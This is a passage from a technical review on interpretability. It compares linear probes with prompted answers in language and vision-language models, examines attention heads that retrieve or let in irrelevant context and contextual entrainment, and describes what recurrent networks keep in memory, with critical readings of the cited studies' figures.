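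The three-label sentences would also allow a more direct test. A researcher could give a model examples of sentiment classification, examples of topic classification or no examples, then probe for both features at the last position. If the topic is as easy to decode with sentiment examples as with none, the examples have amplified sentiment without removing the topic.

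## What reaches the answer and what stays inside

A model can weaken a feature relative to others without removing it, so an ignored feature may still be present in the hidden state that produces the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues traced features from the hidden states of vision-language models to their logits.

### From hidden states to logits

Most of the tests used computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects. Each object was a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of eight colours and made of metal or rubber. For 2,400 scenes, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" Each question included the object's shape and only the other details needed to single it out, so a question about the only sphere in a scene left out its colour, size and material. An equal number of questions were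 about objects that were not in the scene.

They trained linear probes on the hidden states that produce the first word of the reply, and on sets of logits of increasing size. The smallest set contained only the logits for "yes" and "no". The next added other forms of the two words, such as "NO", making about 10 to 13 tokens. The larger sets contained the tokens that reached the highest logits anywhere in the training data, and the smallest of these had about as many tokens as the model has layers (30 to 40). The table gives the probes' accuracy in Qwen3-VL-8B for the object in the question.

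| What the probe reads | Colour | Material | Size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All forms of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| As many logits as layers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Five times as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information about colour, but a few dozen logits contain nearly as much as the best hidden state. This is possible because every logit is a different weighted sum of the same final hidden state. Suppose that this state is (a, b), where a is +1 if the object is present and −1 if it is absent, and b is +1 if the object is blue and −1 if it isn't. Three of the logits are

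yes = 10 + 2a, no = 10 − 2a, blue = b

The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits is 4a, whatever the object's colour. If the object is present, the probability that the model replies "blue" is about 16 in a million for a blue object and 2 in a million for any other. Colour therefore has practically no effect on the reply, but anyone who can see the logit for "blue" can tell the colour exactly.

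Users can sometimes see such logits, because many commercial services show the 20 highest. When Fedzechkina and colleagues limited the probes to these, accuracy for colour in Qwen3-VL-8B still reached 0.48. In a separate test, 100 questions were enough data for a probe to beat chance.

They also used a tuned lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into an estimate of the final logits. A linear probe using the estimates for "yes" and "no" at every layer recovered the target's colour in Qwen3-VL-8B with an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.85 from an equal number of final logits. The estimates were slightly better for the number of other objects in the scene, with an average error of 1.13 against 1.27. A probe can therefore recover about as much from the final logits as from a record of the model's internal processing, and the final logits are much easier to obtain.

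### How much comes from the question

Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that the hidden states encode every attribute of the scene, and that probes recover nearly all of them with near-ceiling accuracy. Probes did less well on the other objects in the scene, where they had to predict, for example, whether at least one of these objects was red or made of metal. Scores for colour, size, material and shape ranged from 0.87 to 0.65 in Qwen3-VL-8B, where chance was 0.50, and the lowest score in Llama-3.2-11B was 0.56. Probes on Qwen's logits scored at or near chance for two of the four attributes (0.51 and 0.50), even with 15 times as many logits as layers.

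These scores can't show that the model encoded the other objects more weakly than the one in the question, because predicting whether any of up to nine objects is metal is harder than predicting whether one particular object is. The probes also read only the position that produces the answer, while the image positions may contain much more information about the rest of the scene.

Probes on the logits recovered an attribute of the object in the question more accurately when the question mentioned that attribute. Fedzechkina and colleagues take this as a sign that the logits preferentially retain information relevant to the task. But a question about a blue cylinder contains the word "blue", so the probe may be detecting the word instead of the colour in the image. Every question named the shape, which is probably why the probes recovered shape perfectly from the hidden states of all three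 models.

Testing the same probe on questions about absent objects could separate the two sources. If it recovers "blue" equally well when the scene contains nothing blue, the question's wording is enough to explain its accuracy. The study trained these probes only on questions about objects that were present.

Attributes the question doesn't mention are better evidence, because the probe can't read them from the text. Probes recovered these attributes above chance from the logits for the various forms of "yes" and "no", and with high accuracy from about half as many logits as the model has layers. So details can reach the logits even when neither the question nor the correct answer depends on them.

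The researchers found a similar pattern in photographs. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about objects such as a bicycle and tested whether a probe could tell if the photograph also contained a person. The probe's accuracy was 0.94 from the best hidden state, 0.50 (chance) from the logits for "yes" and "no", and 0.92 from 13 times as many logits as the model has layers. The questions never mentioned a person, but their wording may have helped the probe here too, because a photograph that prompts a question about a tennis racket is more likely to include a person than one that prompts a question about a zebra.

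Fedzechkina and colleagues also added noise or blur to some of the images, which often changed the models' answers from "yes" to "no". They report that a probe can identify the type and level of this noise with high accuracy even from the two main logits, but their results don't support this. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on these logits identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.37, where chance was 0.33, and predicted its level with a squared error of 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the baseline. In the other two models, the accuracy for the type of noise was only 0.49 and 0.51.

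The poor recovery makes sense because a high logit for "no" can mean either that the image is too blurred or that the object isn't there. Noise affects the answer, yet it is hard to recover from the two logits that decide it. The object's colour is easy to recover from a few dozen logits, even though it should not affect the answer when the question doesn't mention it.

### Emphasis in a sentence

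A model can also fail to report a feature that the prompt asks for. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) examined which words people emphasise when they read a sentence aloud. A program labelled each word in audiobook recordings as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on its pitch, energy and duration. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3.8 27B only the text. They used a linear probe to predict the labels from its hidden states, and also asked the model to label the words itself.

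| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Give each word its most common label | 62.0% |
| Probe on the embedding layer, which has no context | 62.9% |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| Ask the model, no examples | 58.6% |
| Ask the model, 500 examples | 62.0% |

Most of the probe's accuracy comes from word identity, since readers rarely emphasise words like "the". The model's processing of context adds only 3.8 points. To isolate this contribution, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at 948 words that were prominent in some places but not in others. They measured how well each method ranked a word's prominent uses above its other uses, where guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.69 on the best layer and 0.52 on the embedding layer. The model's answers scored 0.53 without examples and 0.63 with 500, so with enough examples they reflected part of what the model encoded about context.

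Refitting the model's label probabilities to adjust the boundaries between the three levels raised its accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%. This suggests that the model's main problem wasn't ranking the words well but putting the boundaries in the wrong places. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest didn't help either.

Prompted models seem to rely partly on a rule about where emphasis usually falls. GPT-4o gave the highest emphasis level to 81.4% of the last words in the test sentences, compared with 31.9% in the recordings. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the gap most likely arises because a prompted model describes a plausible way to read the sentence instead of how this particular reader read it. Two people who read the same text agreed on only 63.8% of the labels, so a reasonable answer could be marked wrong because it differs from the recording.

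The gap was much larger for Qwen2-Audio, which takes the recording as input. A probe on its language model reached 74.4%, but the prompted model reached only 39.2%, less than the 48.0% it would have scored by calling every word non-prominent. The prompted model mostly failed to do the task. When allowed to answer freely on 20 sentences, it usually repeated the words without labelling them, and 93 of the 94 labels it did give were "non-prominent". The researchers also probed the base version of the model but prompted the version trained to follow instructions. For both reasons, the 35-point difference is poor evidence of how much information about emphasis fails to reach the answer.

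### What a probe gains from its labels

A probe learns from many labelled examples what counts as a correct answer, while a prompted model has to infer this from its instructions and perhaps a few examples. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) provide a way to estimate how much this difference matters. They studied what a language model encodes about a request that may require a tool, such as a search engine or a booking system. They classified each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does.

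They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, using 1,600 labelled requests, and tested them on 920 others. A prediction counted as correct only if it got all three labels right. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes were correct for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models themselves were correct for only 54.4% to 69.5% when prompted with the definitions and four solved examples.

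But Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, without hidden states from these models. One that used only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters reached 86.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the prompted model scored 68.0% and the probe 94.0%, so the text classifier covered 18 of the 26 points between them, and the hidden states were needed only for the other 8. Much of the gap could come from learning the labels rather than from information the model encodes but can't express.

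Some of the labels depend on conventions that are hard to convey in a short prompt. For example, the researchers labeled a request for Cristiano Ronaldo's current club as needing outside information, but not a request for the element with the symbol Fe. A model that can name Ronaldo's club from memory might reasonably give a different label. Llama's answers were much less accurate than the probe on whether a request needs outside information (78.8% against 97.3%), but almost as accurate on whether it changes something (98.0% against 99.2%). The prompt for the second question included an explicit rule to go by the verbs in the request.

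Choo and colleagues tested the probes and the text classifiers on 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already gives the number of cables in stock. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text classifiers' to 36–39%. The hidden states evidently encode something beyond surface cues, although the fall suggests that the probes partly relied on those cues too. The study did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool.

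Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that giving the probe and the model the same number of examples would not make the comparison between them fairer. They treat the probe as a measuring instrument, which would only become less precise if trained on fewer sentences. To control for what the probe learns on its own, they compare its accuracy on the best layer with its accuracy on the embedding layer. This is a good test of what the hidden states encode, and it supports the claim that Qwen3.8 27B encodes some information about emphasis that it gets from context.

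It doesn't show whether the model is unable to report the information or just hasn't learned what the labels mean. Training the model to give the labels in words, using the same examples as the probe, would test this directly. If a little training closed the gap, the original problem was mainly in matching encoded information to the requested answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found this kind of failure with bird photographs, where a new last layer corrected many errors without changing the hidden states.

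### Vision-language models and their own encoders

In most vision-language models, a projection layer connects the vision encoder to the language model. If the model answers badly, a researcher can probe each stage to find where it loses the relevant information. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) did this for two small models, LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B and Phi-3.5 4.2B, which did poorly on simple questions about line charts and pictures of two circles. Linear probes could extract the information needed for both tasks from the vision encoder and the projection layer. The paper concludes that the information reaches the language model but not the answer.

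However, only the probes were trained on these specific tasks. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) partly addresses this by training probes on the vision encoder, the projection layer and the language model's output, then comparing all three with the model's written answer. If a probe succeeds on the vision encoder but fails on the language model's output, the language model has probably lost the information or made it harder to decode. If probes succeed at every stage but the written answer is wrong, the problem arises when the model turns the information into words, or the model may have misinterpreted the question. The earlier results for PaliGemma look more like the second case, because a probe could decode an object's usual colour from inside its language model about ten times as often as the model could name it.

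A vision encoder that scores higher on probes doesn't necessarily produce a better vision-language model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) combined different encoders with a language model using the same training recipe. The vision transformer ViT-B had higher probing accuracy than the smaller ViT-S, but the model built on ViT-B performed worse overall. Three larger versions of another encoder, MaxViT, also scored much higher on probes than the smallest version but led to weaker vision-language models. The paper suggests that a probe on features of the whole image misses some of the spatial detail that a vision-language model needs.

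The language model can also make up for weaknesses in the encoder's output. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) switched off selected parts of the attention in three vision-language models. They found that the encoders' output already contained semantic information about the image that the language model could readily use. When the image representations had less context to draw on, the language model compensated enough to recover most of its performance. A weak probe result at the encoder therefore doesn't limit how well the full model can answer.

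### When the model outperforms the probe

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, report cases in which the model gives correct answers but linear probes do badly. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B yes-or-no questions about 570 visual attributes of objects and people in photographs. For each attribute, they also trained linear readouts on 16 images that had it and 16 that didn't. These are the five attributes with the largest gaps, with the best of three readouts for each.

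| Attribute | Best linear readout | Model's answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caucasian | 59.5% | 93.2% |
| Black-haired | 61.0% | 93.9% |
| Laughing | 65.9% | 95.1% |
| Pale blue | 65.2% | 93.5% |
| Bright blue | 67.0% | 94.3% |

The readouts used the average of all the image vectors that covered the object or person. This may have hidden small details such as a laughing mouth. Suppose a person covers 100 image patches, and laughing raises one number in the vectors for four of those patches by 1. If that number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each patch, its average over all 100 patches rises by 0.04, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The best guess from this average is right 58% of the time. A model that attends only to the four relevant patches can be right 84% of the time.

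De Senneville and colleagues suggest this explanation for the three attributes that describe part of a person. It works less well for pale and bright blue, which may cover a whole object. These are also the most extreme of 570 cases, so chance has probably exaggerated the gaps. Averaged across all attributes, the model was right 83.0% of the time and the trained probe 69.6%. For object names, where each method chose among four common objects, the probe did better, with 86.8% against the model's 82.3%.

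With so few labelled images, a probe may also fail to find the best direction even when a linear readout would work. De Senneville and colleagues therefore derived a readout from the language model itself. They measured how small changes in the average image vector v change the hidden state that produces the answer to a fixed question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" They averaged these effects over several images to get a matrix J, and used it to score each possible answer t:

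zₜ = wₜ · J(v − v₀)

Here v₀ is the average of v over those images, and wₜ contains the weights the model uses to compute the logit for t. The result is a linear approximation of how the model reads the image. Computing it requires no labels because it uses the model's own response to the question.

In a test with four colours and 16 images of each, the trained probe was right 55.0% of the time, this readout 72.5%, and the full model 90.0%. The linear readout closed about half of the gap between the probe and the model, so the probe had missed information that can be extracted linearly. De Senneville and colleagues think a probe with few labels and no question to guide it relies on whatever is most prominent in the image vectors, which is usually the object's identity.

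They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. For each of the 570 attributes, they added a direction to the image vectors to try to reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. Directions derived from the language model reversed the answer in 89.5% of tests, compared with 38.6% for directions from the trained probe. However, each added vector was as long as the average image vector, and as Che and Li found with Gemma, an effect of such a large intervention may not occur at the values that ordinary images produce.

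## How attention retrieves relevant context and lets in irrelevant context

In a transformer, the position that produces an answer gets most of the necessary information from other positions in the prompt, and only attention can move information between positions. Attention can also bring in information from words unrelated to the question.

### One attention head as a retrieval step

An attention head works somewhat like a search. From the hidden state at the current position it computes a query vector q. From the hidden state at every position it can read, it computes a key k and a value v. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies:

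weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

output = Σ (weight on position j) × vⱼ

Real models also divide the scores q·k by a constant and pass the output through another matrix.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, "Computers", "Germany" and "is", and the right continuation is "Berlin". The head attends from "is". With an attention weight of 1, the value at "Germany" would add 2 to the logit for "Berlin", and the value at "Computers" would add 40 to the logit for "software".

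| Token | Score | Weight | What the head adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computers | 0 | 0.042 | 1.68 to "software" |
| Germany | 3 | 0.844 | 1.69 to "Berlin" |
| is | 1 | 0.114 | nothing |

The head gives "Germany" 20 times as much attention weight as "Computers", but the value at "Computers" is so much larger that the head supports "software" about as strongly as "Berlin". A small attention weight therefore doesn't imply a small effect.

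An irrelevant token also takes weight away from the others, since the weights add up to one. Without "Computers", the weight on "Germany" would be 0.881 and the head would add 1.76 to "Berlin" instead of 1.69. A hundred unrelated tokens with a score of 0 would reduce the weight on "Germany" to 0.16 and its contribution to 0.33. A head can make an irrelevant token's weight tiny, but no finite score makes it exactly zero. Other components may have to reduce the token's influence later, as the denoising heads that Cho and colleagues studied seem to do.

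### Heads that fetch the answer

Some attention heads specialise in retrieving the passage a model needs. Wu and colleagues (2025) called these retrieval heads and linked them to how accurately models use facts from long texts. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) looked for them in five language models by ranking heads on how strongly they attended to the answer in a helpful sentence and pushed the output towards it. The study then blocked attention from the last position to that sentence in 14 to 17 of the top-ranked heads, excluding a few that also ranked highly for a different role. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helpful sentence had raised the correct answer's logit by 0.77 on average, and blocking these heads lowered it by 0.49. In Pythia-6.9B, the sentence had raised it by 0.69, and blocking lowered it by only 0.07. Blocking random heads changed the logit by at most 0.04 in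 any model. Retrieval therefore depends on fairly few heads in some models and on many more in others.

Copying even a single name from the prompt depends on more than the last position's attention to that name. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B five kinds of prompt containing one of 100 names, such as "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. When they let only a window of consecutive layers attend to the name, the model never produced it if the window was in the first half of its 36 layers. It did with windows in the second half, and the best 12-layer windows succeeded almost every time. The layers around the 20th and those at the very end contributed most, while those around the 24th contributed little. These success rates apply only to the easier cases, because the researchers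 had first dropped examples that failed when other tokens couldn't attend to the name.

When He and colleagues stopped those other tokens from attending to the name, the last position could still attend to it directly, yet almost half the time the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five prompts, it often gave a wrong name or none at all. In these prompts, the last position attended much less to the name, and restoring that attention corrected nearly all the answers.

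Word order may explain the results. In the two prompts that failed most, the words that identify the name as the answer come after it, as in "Orwell is my friend". A name's hidden state can't reflect later words, so the link between "Orwell" and "friend" has to form at a later position. In the other three prompts, those words come before the name, as in "The name printed on the badge is Orwell", so the name's hidden state can already contain the link.

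The other tokens rarely held the name themselves. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, almost every answer was wrong. Adding a correct and fairly specific description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced more right answers, though most were still wrong. Adding "a human" instead hardly helped.

### Stored but not available for the answer

A model may also store an attribute in a place but not retrieve it from there. In *Slot Machines* (2026), Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Probes trained on the hidden states at the full stops decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except for the first one in the list.

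In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob encode both "tall" and "cool". The model keeps the two traits apart by encoding them along different directions. The probe weights for the current character's trait and the previous character's trait had a correlation of only 0.11.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the second copy of Alice's trait by transferring hidden states between versions of a prompt that differed in who had which name or trait. When the question was who came after Alice, changing what Bob's tokens encoded about the previous character shifted the model towards a different name. When the question was whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character was called, the same kind of change had almost no effect, even though a probe could have answered those questions from Bob's tokens. Changing Alice's own tokens did have an effect. The model's queries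 apparently match "tall" when it describes the current character but not when it describes the previous one.

This usually does no harm, because the model can go back to Alice's tokens. It matters in a sentence like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where the model may need to attach two facts to the word "food". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at saying who prepared or consumed what, and several larger open models regularly made mistakes. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually handled the combined sentence correctly, so the difficulty is not inherent in language models. The study did not establish how these two models do it.

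### How an unrelated sentence weakens the right answer

Kukreja and colleagues studied retrieval of irrelevant text by adding different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measuring the change in the logit for "Berlin". "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised the logit by 4.8, and the false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1 even though it contains no competing answer, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

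Those figures come from one prompt. Averages over many facts are smaller for helpful text and vary for unrelated text. The table also shows how much the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit of any other answer changes.

| Model | Helpful text: logit | Short unrelated text: logit | Short: gap | Long unrelated text: logit | Long: gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.77 | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
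| Mistral-7B | +0.50 | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.96 | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.69 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.68 | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

Probabilities depend on the gaps between logits, so the drop in the correct logit can overstate the damage to the prediction. In Llama, the short text lowered the correct logit by 1.45, but the highest competing logit fell nearly as much. In Qwen, the short text helped. The long text narrowed the gap between the correct logit and its highest competitor in every model.

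The loss does not seem to begin with the subject of the question. Feed-forward blocks add related information to the hidden state of a word like "Germany", and they added practically the same amount with and without the unrelated text. They also added related information to the hidden states of unrelated words like "Computers".

Some heads then copied unrelated words to the last position. Kukreja and colleagues showed this by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and replacing the value it read at one word with another word's value, which shifted the head's output towards the new word. These heads copied much more when the prompt repeated an earlier pattern, but 7% to 26% of the effect remained when it didn't.

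Other heads, in the middle layers, were more selective, giving 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in a matching sentence and only about 1% to unrelated text. The researchers had chosen these heads partly for ignoring unrelated text, so this gap is less impressive than it looks. Even when these heads ignore unrelated text, it can still influence the answer by other routes.

To test this, the researchers replaced the last-position outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of the layers with those from a run without the unrelated text. In the four models other than Qwen, this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. Blocking the same heads' attention to the unrelated text raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the influence was therefore indirect, probably because earlier layers or other positions had already absorbed the unrelated content. The replacement is not a practical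 fix because it also removed 33% to 87% of the benefit of helpful text.

### Intrusion heads

To find heads that contribute to the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head a score:

score = average of (attention to the unrelated text × fall in the head's direct contribution to the correct logit)

They counted a rise in the contribution as zero. They call the top-scoring heads intrusion heads, and most are in the last third of the layers.

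The researchers then split these heads' output into the part from the unrelated text and the part from the rest of the prompt. The unrelated text promoted its own words but did little to lower the correct answer's logit directly. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the heads' contribution to the correct logit fell by 2.95, and only 0.04 of this came from the unrelated text. The remainder came from weaker support for the correct answer from the rest of the prompt.

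Lost attention weight, as in the three-token example, can explain part of this. But in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the largest loss was in what the heads read from the last position, and earlier layers had probably already changed the hidden state there. In Llama, the heads' total contribution fell by only 0.06, so they directly account for very little of the average fall of 1.45.

Intrusion heads and retrieval heads are mostly different, but some heads are both. The top 20 of each kind had three to six heads in common, depending on the model, whereas two random sets would share about half a head on average. Switching off every intrusion head could therefore also impair the model's use of helpful text.

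### Masking the heads, and an oracle

For a practical test, Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of its heads, and left out the retrieval heads. They blocked these heads' attention from the last position to the context, which shifts the weight to the remaining tokens. In the three-token example, this would remove the 1.68 added to "software" and raise the support for "Berlin" from 1.69 to 1.76.

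They applied this to all the models except GPT-2 XL. The tasks were two sets of maths problems with irrelevant facts (GSM-DC and GSM-IC), questions that combine two Wikipedia passages (HotpotQA), and medical questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA). The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text each intervention recovered.

| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Last position replaced |
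|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking 20 heads recovered less than masking 10, probably because the larger set included heads that also retrieve useful text. The 10-head result for PubMedQA is uncertain because a breakdown elsewhere in the study gives 45.3%, and using that figure would lower the average to about 52%.

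With eight irrelevant passages added to HotpotQA, Qwen's accuracy fell from 72% to 22%, and masking raised it to 52%. But with four passages, masking lowered Qwen's accuracy from 50% to 46% and did not change Llama's.

It is also unclear why the method works as well as it does. On the simple factual questions used to choose the heads, masking ten of them in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by only 0.009 when the unrelated text was short and 0.015 when it was long. Small effects might add up over the many tokens of a longer answer, but the researchers did not show this.

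The method also requires someone to specify which tokens count as context, and it does not distinguish useful context from useless context. When a prompt contained both helpful and unrelated text, masking 20 intrusion heads across all of that text made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, even though these 20 did not include the main retrieval heads.

The last column of the table reports an oracle, an intervention that uses information a deployed model wouldn't have. For every token the model generated, the researchers replaced the last position's residual stream with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. They did this with only two layers remaining. By then, the state at the last position largely determines the next token, so recovery should be high wherever the damage began.

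The 97.6% recovery therefore doesn't prove that the damage arises at that layer or that intrusion heads cause it. It also doesn't show that a model could recover this much by itself, because the oracle needs the clean run, and anyone who had that run could use its answer directly. The oracle also isn't a strict upper limit, since the models did better with it on GSM-IC than they did without any irrelevant text.

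### Favouring words because they appeared

Language models tend to give a word a higher probability merely because it has appeared in the prompt. For example, the probability of "Tokyo" rises after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment in 2025 and traced it to a small set of attention heads.

Intrusion heads also promote words from the context, but in Llama-3.1-8B, Kukreja and colleagues found no overlap between their top 20 intrusion heads and the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues had linked to entrainment for capitals. Two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average, so the two sets are essentially unrelated. Evidently, more than one group of heads can promote words from the context.

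Entrainment also affects whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), Liu and Chu tested 26 models, for example by putting "Paris is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in. In six models they examined closely, the average log-probability of the earlier sentence's tokens rose by 2.02, making a typical token about 7.5 times as likely. Those models answered 74.1% of factual questions correctly without the extra sentence. Accuracy fell to 55.9% with a true sentence about something else and 46.5% with a false one about the subject of the question. The rise in log-probability was somewhat smaller in larger models. On opinion questions, it was 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 3.35 in the largest they tested.

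Researchers disagree about whether the same heads cause entrainment for every kind of fact. Niu and colleagues found largely different heads for different relations, such as a country's capital or a fruit's colour. Liu and Chu searched for heads separately for each of 16 relations and kept those that at least half of the searches selected, which were 2% to 4% of all heads. Switching off these shared heads reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the heads for a particular relation reduced it to 0.05.

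Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, reached a more favourable conclusion about shared heads. They tested 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts like the one about Tokyo, and measured how much of the lost gap between the right answer and the distractor they could restore. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a higher score means overcorrection. Intervening on 80 heads found by searching all the relations together gave a score of 1.46, compared with 1.40 for 80 heads found for the relation being tested.

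Most of this disagreement may come from the number of heads. Eighty heads are about 8% of Llama's 1,024, at least twice the proportion that Liu and Chu switched off. Zheng and Shi also tried smaller sets:

| Heads switched off | Heads found for the same relation | Heads found most often across relations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 80 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

With 20 to 40 heads (2% to 4%), the shared set restored roughly a third to two thirds of the gap. This is consistent with the halving that Liu and Chu observed, though the two scores aren't strictly comparable because Zheng and Shi looked at single words and kept only cases in which the distractor had clearly narrowed the gap. Heads chosen for the specific relation did no better than the shared set at these sizes.

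The relation still makes some difference. Zheng and Shi found that a set of heads scored 0.51 above the average set on the relation used to find it, 0.07 above on similar relations, and 0.05 below on dissimilar ones. On average, a set found for one relation shared 33 of its 80 heads with the set found for all relations together, compared with about six expected by chance. Entrainment thus seems to depend on some heads that are shared across relations and others that vary with the relation.

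Switching off relation-specific sets also helps accuracy less than switching off the shared heads. In Liu and Chu's experiments, it removed almost all the entrainment but raised accuracy with a distracting sentence only from 60.7% to 62.1%. Switching off the shared heads removed only about half the entrainment, yet raised accuracy to 64.5%. Without a distracting sentence, accuracy fell by 6.8 points with the relation-specific sets off and by 2.3 with the shared heads off. Searching on a single relation probably also picks out heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind. Zheng and Shi likewise found that switching off relation-specific sets did more harm to performance on ordinary factual questions. Even with the shared heads off, accuracy with a distracting sentence remained well below the 77.5% that the unaltered models achieved without one, so most of the accuracy lost to distraction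 has other causes.

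## What memory keeps of features not needed at the time

A recurrent network can't look back at earlier inputs as a transformer can, so anything it may need later has to stay in its hidden state. Every network has this problem with its training data. After training, a model can use only what its weights preserve of a training text, unless someone puts the text back into the prompt.

### Remembering an object for one task or for several

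In *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024) trained recurrent networks on N-back tasks to find out what their hidden states retain. The network receives six pictures of objects in sequence and outputs whether the current object matches the one N steps earlier, where N is 1, 2 or 3. Depending on the task, the objects must match in location, identity or category, giving nine tasks in all. Two different chairs, for example, would match in category but not in identity.

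Each picture showed one of eight objects from four categories, in one of four locations and at varying angles. A ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs processed each picture and passed its output to the recurrent network. Probes on that output decoded location and category perfectly and identity with 99.57% accuracy, so any loss of these features happened later. The recurrent network also received a code for the current task with each picture, so it had the information it needed to ignore the two features the task didn't require, starting with the first object.

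Lei and colleagues trained some networks on a single task, others on all three features with one value of N, and others on all nine tasks. They then probed the hidden state at the first step of each sequence. The relevant feature was fully decodable in every network. Networks trained on a single task generally encoded the other two features poorly, but networks trained on all three features encoded the currently irrelevant ones with more than 85% decodability, even when trained with only one value of N. The difference therefore came from the variety of features in training, not the variety of delays.

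The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because each probe only had to separate one value of a feature from all the others. If the four locations are equally common and the test data are not balanced, a probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time, or 87.5% with eight equally common identities. The contrast with the single-task networks is better evidence. The 85% was also measured when the first object appeared, before the network had to hold anything over a delay. Lei and colleagues report a consistent pattern at other steps. In an example network trained on all nine tasks, the relevant feature was encoded more robustly than the irrelevant ones, and its values were further apart. Without an untrained baseline, we can't tell whether training on one feature suppressed the others or training on all three enhanced them.

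### Same feature, different directions

A network may encode the same feature differently in two tasks. To test this, Lei and colleagues trained a probe while the network performed one task and tested it while the same network performed another. Probes transferred well in plain recurrent networks, but poorly in GRUs and LSTMs, two common types with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed at each step, that controls how much of a unit's old content the network keeps and how much new content it lets in.

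Suppose an object's location x is +1 or −1, and a gated network's hidden state is (x, 0) during the category task and (0, x) during the identity task. Location is equally decodable in both tasks, but a probe trained only on the category task could learn to read just the first number, which carries no information about location in the identity task. A probe trained on both tasks could add the two numbers and always be right. In a plain network, the state might be (x, 0) in both tasks, so the first probe would transfer. Lei and colleagues suggest that task-specific encodings may make it harder for gated networks to generalise to new tasks, since a readout that learned to use location in one task would not work in another.

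The directions also change over time. Probes trained when an object appeared did badly on the hidden states of later steps, even though new probes could still decode the object. Lei and colleagues found that the old probes worked on later steps if they were rotated. The rotation for the first step after an object appeared was the same for the first object in the sequence as for later ones, but the next step needed a different rotation. The network therefore encodes an object seen one step ago in different directions from an object seen two steps ago, much as Qwen3-32B used different directions for the current and the previous character in a list. In networks trained on all three features, the encoding turned partly back towards its original directions when the network had to retrieve the object for comparison.

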